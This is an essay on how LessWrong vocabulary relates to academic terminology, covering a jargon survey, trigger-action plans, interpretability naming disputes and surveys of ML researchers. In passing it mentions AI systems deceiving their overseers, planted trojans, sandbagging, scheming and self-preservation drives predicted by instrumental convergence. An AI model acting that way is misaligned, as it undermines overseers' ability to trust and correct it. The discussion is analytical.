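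The 53 respondents came from six chatrooms and the owner's list of friends. They saw twelve terms and said whether each came from LessWrong, academia or neither. Most of the terms gave few clues to their origin. "Observer effect," which sounds academic, and "ugh field," which sounds like LessWrong, were easy cases for comparison.

The owner published the method and two predictions beforehand. The weak prediction was that at least 80 percent of respondents would be wrong about at least one term. The strong prediction added that at least half would be wrong about four or more. The owner's *Jargon Survey* page gives the full results, here with the most frequent mistakes first:

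| Term | Origin marked correct | Answered "academia" | Answered "LessWrong" | Answered "neither" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map and territory | Neither | 58.5% | 22.6% | 18.9% | 81.1% |
| Chinese robber fallacy | LessWrong | 50.9% | 22.6% | 26.4% | 77.4% |
| Optimizer's curse | Academia | 30.2% | 58.6% | 13.2% | 71.8% |
| Motte and bailey | Academia | 35.8% | 50.9% | 13.2% | 64.2% |
| Anti-inductive | LessWrong | 43.4% | 39.6% | 17.0% | 60.4% |
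| Alief | Academia | 49.1% | 41.5% | 9.4% | 50.9% |
| Illusion of transparency | Academia | 66.0% | 24.5% | 9.4% | 33.9% |
| Terminal vs. instrumental values | Academia | 67.9% | 26.4% | 5.7% | 32.1% |
| Inside view/outside view | Academia | 75.5% | 22.6% | 1.9% | 24.5% |
| Epistemic learned helplessness | LessWrong | 18.9% | 79.2% | 1.9% | 20.8% |
| Ugh field | LessWrong | 0% | 94.3% | 5.7% | 5.7% |
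| Observer effect | Academia | 98.1% | 0% | 1.9% | 1.9% |

(The figures for "optimizer's curse" add up to 102 percent, so one of them must be slightly off.)

The owner's conclusion that both predictions had come true, and that members might be seriously alienated from the people whose ideas they use, is too strong. Only "map and territory" passed 80 percent, and the owner set it aside because its originator, Alfred Korzybski, may or may not count as an academic. The next highest figure was 77.4 percent for the "Chinese robber fallacy," two respondents short of the threshold. The owner called this "close enough," but the purpose of fixing a threshold in advance is to prevent such allowances. The strong prediction included the same threshold, so it failed too.

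The other half of the strong prediction did hold. Even without "map and territory," most respondents were wrong about five terms. For four of them, the share of wrong answers was well over 50 percent. The fifth was "alief," a philosopher's word for an automatic reaction that conflicts with what a person believes, such as fear on a glass floor that they know is safe. Its share of wrong answers passed 50 percent by a single respondent, and "academia" was still the most popular answer.

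Respondents also made mistakes in both directions. Half credited LessWrong with "motte and bailey," the philosopher Nicholas Shackel's name for retreating to a modest claim under criticism and returning to a bolder one later. But half credited academia with the "Chinese robber fallacy," a community name for making a group look bad with a list of true stories, which anyone can compile about a large enough group. Averaged over the terms, 32 percent of answers credited LessWrong with an academic term, and 28 percent credited academia with a LessWrong one. This looks more like guessing from how a term sounds than like a community claiming other people's ideas.

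Readers miss research only when they mistake an academic term for a community invention. Someone who thinks a blogger coined "motte and bailey" may not think to look for a philosophy paper. The opposite mistake, such as taking the "Chinese robber fallacy" for an academic term, at worst leads to a fruitless search. Scott Alexander credited the source when he popularized "motte and bailey," but most respondents still got the term's origin wrong.

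The survey had no comparison group either. One commenter doubted that scientists would do any better, since almost no scientific law is named after its discoverer. Another would have asked respondents for probabilities, because members who know they are unsure can look a term up, while those who are confidently wrong probably won't.

### The woman who coined "ugh field"

The survey may have had the wrong answer even to one of its easy questions. A commenter said she coined "ugh field" between 2001 and 2003, years before LessWrong opened, in conversations with friends at the University of California, Santa Barbara. She used it for a kind of procrastination in which mild anxiety about a deadline drove her to video games, which left her less time and made her more anxious. In about 2008, two of the friends took the term to the institute that later became MIRI, and a LessWrong post followed in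 2010. If she's right, the three respondents who answered "neither" were arguably correct.

She wasn't upset. She thought the term was spreading on its own by then, and joked that an academic would one day turn it into a law and get the credit.

Others disagreed about whether origins matter. One commenter argued that most mathematicians couldn't say who first thought of the concepts they use, and that this doesn't seem to have hurt mathematics. The commenter added that anyone who wants to know about aliefs can search for the word and find an encyclopedia article that cites the papers. The survey's author replied that "alief" was an easy case and that the source of "terminal and instrumental values" had been hard to find. In the author's view, people tend to stop looking once they reach a popular post they assume is the original, so they miss whatever else the originator wrote. The commenter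 answered that most people with one good idea don't have a dozen more, and that members have other things to do with their time.

A better argument for knowing the source is that ideas change as people pass them on. Someone who hears a theorem slightly wrong can try to prove it and discover the mistake, but this rarely works in philosophy or psychology. One commenter added that many concepts come out of disputes. A claim that looks absurd by itself may have been a sensible correction to something even more absurd, and readers who don't know about the dispute will dismiss it.

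The survey doesn't settle this, because it tested what members remembered, not whether they could find the research when they needed it.

### Trigger-action plans

The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer distinguishes a goal intention, such as "I intend to exercise more," from an implementation intention, which is a plan for when to act, in the form "I intend to do y when I encounter situation z" (Gollwitzer and Brandstatter, 1997, *Implementation Intentions and Effective Goal Pursuit*). For example, someone might intend to put on running shoes as soon as they get home from work.

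In their first study, participants completed difficult goals about three times as often when they had made such plans. People who make plans may be more motivated, so in the second study the researchers gave everyone the same difficult goal and told half of them to form an implementation intention, and the benefit was similar.

CFAR teaches a technique nearly the same as implementation intentions under the name "trigger-action planning," or TAP. A member who knew only CFAR's name for it could easily miss decades of experiments. But the CFAR handbook's chapter *Trigger-Action Planning* calls the technique "our version of implementation intentions" and names Gollwitzer. It also cites a combined analysis of 94 studies with 8,461 participants, in which people who formed these intentions did better than control groups by an average of 0.65 standard deviations.

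LessWrong's *Trigger-Action Planning* wikitag also gives the academic name, saying that TAPs were "formerly" called implementation intentions. "Formerly" is misleading, because psychologists never stopped using the term. The wikitag's description credits the psychology literature but doesn't name a psychologist or a study. *If-then planning*, by Bieleke, Keller and Gollwitzer, looks back on almost thirty years of research on implementation intentions. Psychologists also call the strategy if-then planning, as that title shows.

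The meaning has shifted a little too. Members began to apply the technique to habits of thought, and some decided the P should stand for "pattern" instead of "plan." A pattern of thinking that nobody planned isn't an implementation intention, so a separate name is now somewhat useful.

Having two names seems to have done little harm in this case. One commenter on *Making intentions concrete*, a 2016 LessWrong post on the technique, used both names in the same sentence, and another thanked the writer for including references. The people who taught the technique kept mentioning the research, so members could find it.

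### Do academics do any better?

Defenders of LessWrong's vocabulary often reply that academics also rename one another's ideas. One member argued that neuro-linguistic programming, a self-help method, had a very similar technique called an "anchor" before psychologists named the "implementation intention." The member saw no great problem with adding another name, especially one as short as "TAP," since people have to remember the technique to use it.

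A new word can also prevent the confusion that arises when people use the same word in different senses. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn described a chemist and a physicist who disagreed about whether a helium atom is a molecule. People from the two fields could talk for some time before noticing that they meant different things by "molecule." LessWrong's "steelmanning" may avoid a similar problem, since the nearest academic term, the "principle of charity," began in the philosophy of language and has since gained other meanings.

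A critic replied that a bad situation doesn't justify making it worse, and that analytic philosophers define their terms fairly carefully. The critic also argued that being entitled to coin words for new ideas doesn't justify coining them for old ones.

It can be hard to tell which LessWrong terms are new names for old ideas. When a member asked for examples of terms with ordinary equivalents, someone translated six from the wiki. Another member accepted "manipulation" for "dark arts" and "self-awareness" for "luminosity," but rejected "reductio ad absurdum" for "fully general counterargument." A reductio shows that a particular claim leads to something absurd, whereas a fully general counterargument is flawed because it works equally well against any claim, true or false. A student who relied on this match would have looked up the wrong literature. The person who had suggested it agreed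 that it was the weakest of the six.

Duplicate names do more harm when two groups of researchers work on the same problem. In *EIS V Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research*, the computer scientist Stephen Casper (2023) complained that this had happened in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI systems. A single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Academic researchers had written about "entanglement" since 2012, and by the time of Casper's post there was enough work for a survey. AI safety researchers called much the same problem "polysemanticity" or "superposition" and, in Casper's view, presented some known ideas as newer than they were.

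But Casper's own history suggests that academics did not use consistent terms. "Polysemous" and "superposition" had appeared in a 2016 academic paper on how computers represent words, and other researchers had written about related ideas as "distributed coding" and "semantic bottlenecking." Casper gave up trying to find out how many names there were.

Some readers thought Casper took the argument too far. He also treated deceptive alignment as almost the same technical problem as a trojan, which is a hidden behavior that an attacker plants in a model to be triggered by a particular signal. One commenter objected that deception is a much fuzzier category. A deceptive model might not behave very differently from an honest one, so methods for finding trojans could miss it. If the commenter is right, researchers should read the work on trojans, as Casper advised, but keep the separate name.

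### What machine learning researchers disliked

In 2022, Gates and Collin Burns tested how academics react to writing about AI safety. They asked 28 machine learning researchers to rate several introductions to the subject. They had picked the researchers at random from the authors of papers at three leading conferences. For each introduction, participants said on seven-point scales how much they liked it, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was. The overall order, from best to worst, was:

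1. Jacob Steinhardt's posts "More Is Different for AI"
2. Gates's own talk about researchers' views on AI
3. Sam Bowman's argument that language researchers should engage with AI safety
4. John Schulman's "Frequent arguments about alignment"
5. Stuart Russell's "Of Myths and Moonshine"
6. Paul Christiano's talk on alignment research
7. Ajeya Cotra's essay on why alignment could be hard
8. Joe Carlsmith's talk on AI systems that seek power

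The last three were favorites in the effective altruism movement. Participants preferred technical material, usually by machine learning researchers. They most often criticized the readings for being too philosophical or speculative, dwelling on extinction and other fears, and lacking empirical evidence. They also wanted to hear from AI researchers.

None of these criticisms is about vocabulary. Gates and Burns had mostly chosen short pieces for a machine learning audience, so the participants didn't see typical LessWrong posts. Nobody compared the same text with and without jargon. The ratings show what kind of argument these researchers liked, but not how they would have reacted to terms like "Moloch" or "ugh field."

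LessWrong readers suggested other explanations in the comments on *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?* One pointed out that Steinhardt's posts hardly mention alignment and make no explicit claim about extinction, so there was less to disagree with. Another suspected that status mattered, because people tend to find an argument deep when it comes from someone they respect and speculative when it comes from a stranger. This commenter wanted to repeat the study with the authors' names swapped. Gates agreed that status was probably important but noted that a talk by Gates, who is not an AI researcher, had done well.

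### How many experts know the terms?

In a later survey, reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 people with a background in machine learning how well they knew four terms from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning. One of the safety terms was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Another was coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed.

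| Term | All experts who had never heard of it or had only heard of it | Academics only |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 33% | 30% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising systems more capable than people) | 58% | 63% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 70% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 80% |
| Logistic regression | 2% | 0% |
| Empirical risk minimization | 43% | 26% |
| Markov random fields | 41% | 44% |

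(The fourth machine learning term, "machine learning algorithms," was familiar to everyone.)

The academics were less familiar with the safety terms, but 44 percent of them also didn't know much about Markov random fields, which are standard university material. Evidently, specialists can work in their field while much of its vocabulary is unfamiliar to them.

Some experts also agreed with an idea without knowing the term for it. In the same survey, 51 percent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, though most of the experts said they had at best heard of the term.

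Field also found that people who were more familiar with "instrumental convergence" were less likely to think that others overstate catastrophic risks. The correlation was weak (−0.23), and Field suggested that some skeptics may not know the literature. An equally plausible explanation is that people who already worry about AI read more about it. The percentages are rough because only about a tenth of the people who received the survey answered it, and many of the safety researchers who responded came from a single fellowship program.

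### Posts that academics can't use

Academics' complaints about LessWrong are more about how its members publish than about their vocabulary. In *Publish or perish* (2023), the AI professor David Krueger urged safety researchers outside universities to write up their work for machine learning conferences. They had told him they didn't because everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they didn't know how to write such papers and they were too busy. Krueger suspected that not publishing also protected them from competition.

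The comments include some direct evidence about wording. A machine learning researcher with an academic background said that LessWrong posts were often even harder to understand than academic papers, and had heard the same from colleagues. Another commenter had shown posts to people in the field. Some assumed that an author they had never heard of wasn't worth reading. Others said the posts had too little code or mathematics for them to judge, or even to be sure what the posts meant.

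A glossary could help with the last complaint only if the writer had an exact meaning in mind. Krueger has argued elsewhere on LessWrong that members debate words like "optimization" without a formal definition or a detailed experiment to refer to, so nobody can tell whether the arguments are right. In that case, these words may not have a local meaning clear enough for academics to learn.

One independent researcher defended writing for specialists, arguing that climate scientists should spend most of their time talking to each other in their own jargon while other people explain the results to the public. He had no peer-reviewed papers from two years of full-time work on AI alignment, but thought his posts and conversations had made his ideas known to many more neuroscientists than papers would have. Another commenter replied that the researcher was unusually energetic about contacting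 academics, and that most members would do better to publish.

Academics can find the forums' writing hard to follow, and forum readers can have the same trouble with academic writing. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* is an academic study that treats web forums as one of the community's main institutions. When someone shared it, a LessWrong reader complained of large blocks of text and couldn't find the main point.

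By late 2025, academics had become much more interested in AI safety, though not always in the forum. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, most academics had dismissed alignment research as fringe until quite recently. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared this attitude to suspicion of "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion," but said AI safety was now a "super, super hot topic" among students. The article attributes the remaining distrust to unsupported claims, close personal ties and a lack of outside review, not to unfamiliar words.

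Forum posts are still easy for academics to overlook. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) described LessWrong and the Alignment Forum as central platforms for some communities, but it covered only peer-reviewed research and so excluded their posts regardless of vocabulary.

Co-authorship patterns show a different division, between AI safety and AI ethics, which deals with present harms such as bias. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one of the two fields. They sorted the papers partly by vocabulary, using 114 keywords for safety and 102 for ethics, and only 9.5 percent of the papers contained words from both lists. Nearly all of these researchers publish in academic venues, so LessWrong's separateness can't fully explain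 the division, and the different words may be a result of it as much as a cause.

### Words that crossed over

The vocabulary has not kept academics away, since they have adopted much of it. The clearest example is the "logit lens," which a pseudonymous LessWrong user, nostalgebraist, introduced in a 2020 post. It is a way of reading a language model's intermediate calculations as if they were its final answer, to see which word it is heading towards. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, cite the post alongside academic papers and describe the method as widely used. They also report criticism that it gives a very incomplete explanation of what a model is doing, but that is a normal scientific objection to the method rather than to its name.

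Their main subject is the word "mechanistic," a useful term that became divisive. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish his work from methods that highlight the parts of an image that influenced a system's answer. The distinction made sense for images. But when his approach spread to language models, academics in that field had already been studying models' inner workings for years without calling their work "mechanistic."

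The newcomers and the academics knew little about each other at first. Until mid-2023, the newcomers shared most of their work on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and chat servers, and at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed formal publication because it might speed up dangerous AI. Many academics didn't know that this research existed, and when it began to appear at conferences, they complained that the newcomers had reinvented their tools. The reading lists in popular beginners' guides started with work from 2021 or 2022, which left out most of the earlier work.

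The division was real, but academics eventually took up the word. Students and funders were excited about "mechanistic" research, so people who had done similar work for years began using the label too. As a result, the word became less precise and now has at least four meanings, ranging from a strict one about cause and effect to any research on how models work.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the groups have since begun to work together more. Its many authors include staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and independent safety organizations, as well as researchers at Harvard, MIT, King's College London and Imperial College London. They also include Casper, who had complained about duplicate names two years earlier.

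Academics can adopt a term without accepting the claims that usually go with it. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), of the UK's AI Security Institute, explain and use "instrumental convergence," "situational awareness" and "sandbagging," which means deliberately doing worse than one can. But they criticize the evidence that current models engage in "scheming," or secretly pursuing goals their developers don't want. They compare research on scheming to 1970s research that claimed apes could learn language, and ask researchers to avoid words that credit a system with human intentions unless the evidence justifies it.

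This criticism is more serious than the complaint that the words are unfamiliar. Everybody understands "scheming," and its familiar meaning suggests a motive before anyone has shown that there is one. A definition on a wiki page wouldn't remove that suggestion.

### Can a researcher get from a wikitag to the literature?

A wiki page could help both academics and community members by giving the academic term for an idea and explaining how its meaning differs from that of the community's term. The pages on trigger-action planning, AI alignment and reward hacking each give researchers another term to search for, though the meanings don't always match exactly. The page on context disasters still lacks the newer term "misgeneralization."

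These four pages aren't a random sample, and those on less important subjects may well be worse. But the faults are easy to correct. On the page about trigger-action planning, an editor could replace "formerly" with "known in psychology as" and link to Gollwitzer's work. LessWrong lists the page's last edit as 3 April 2025.
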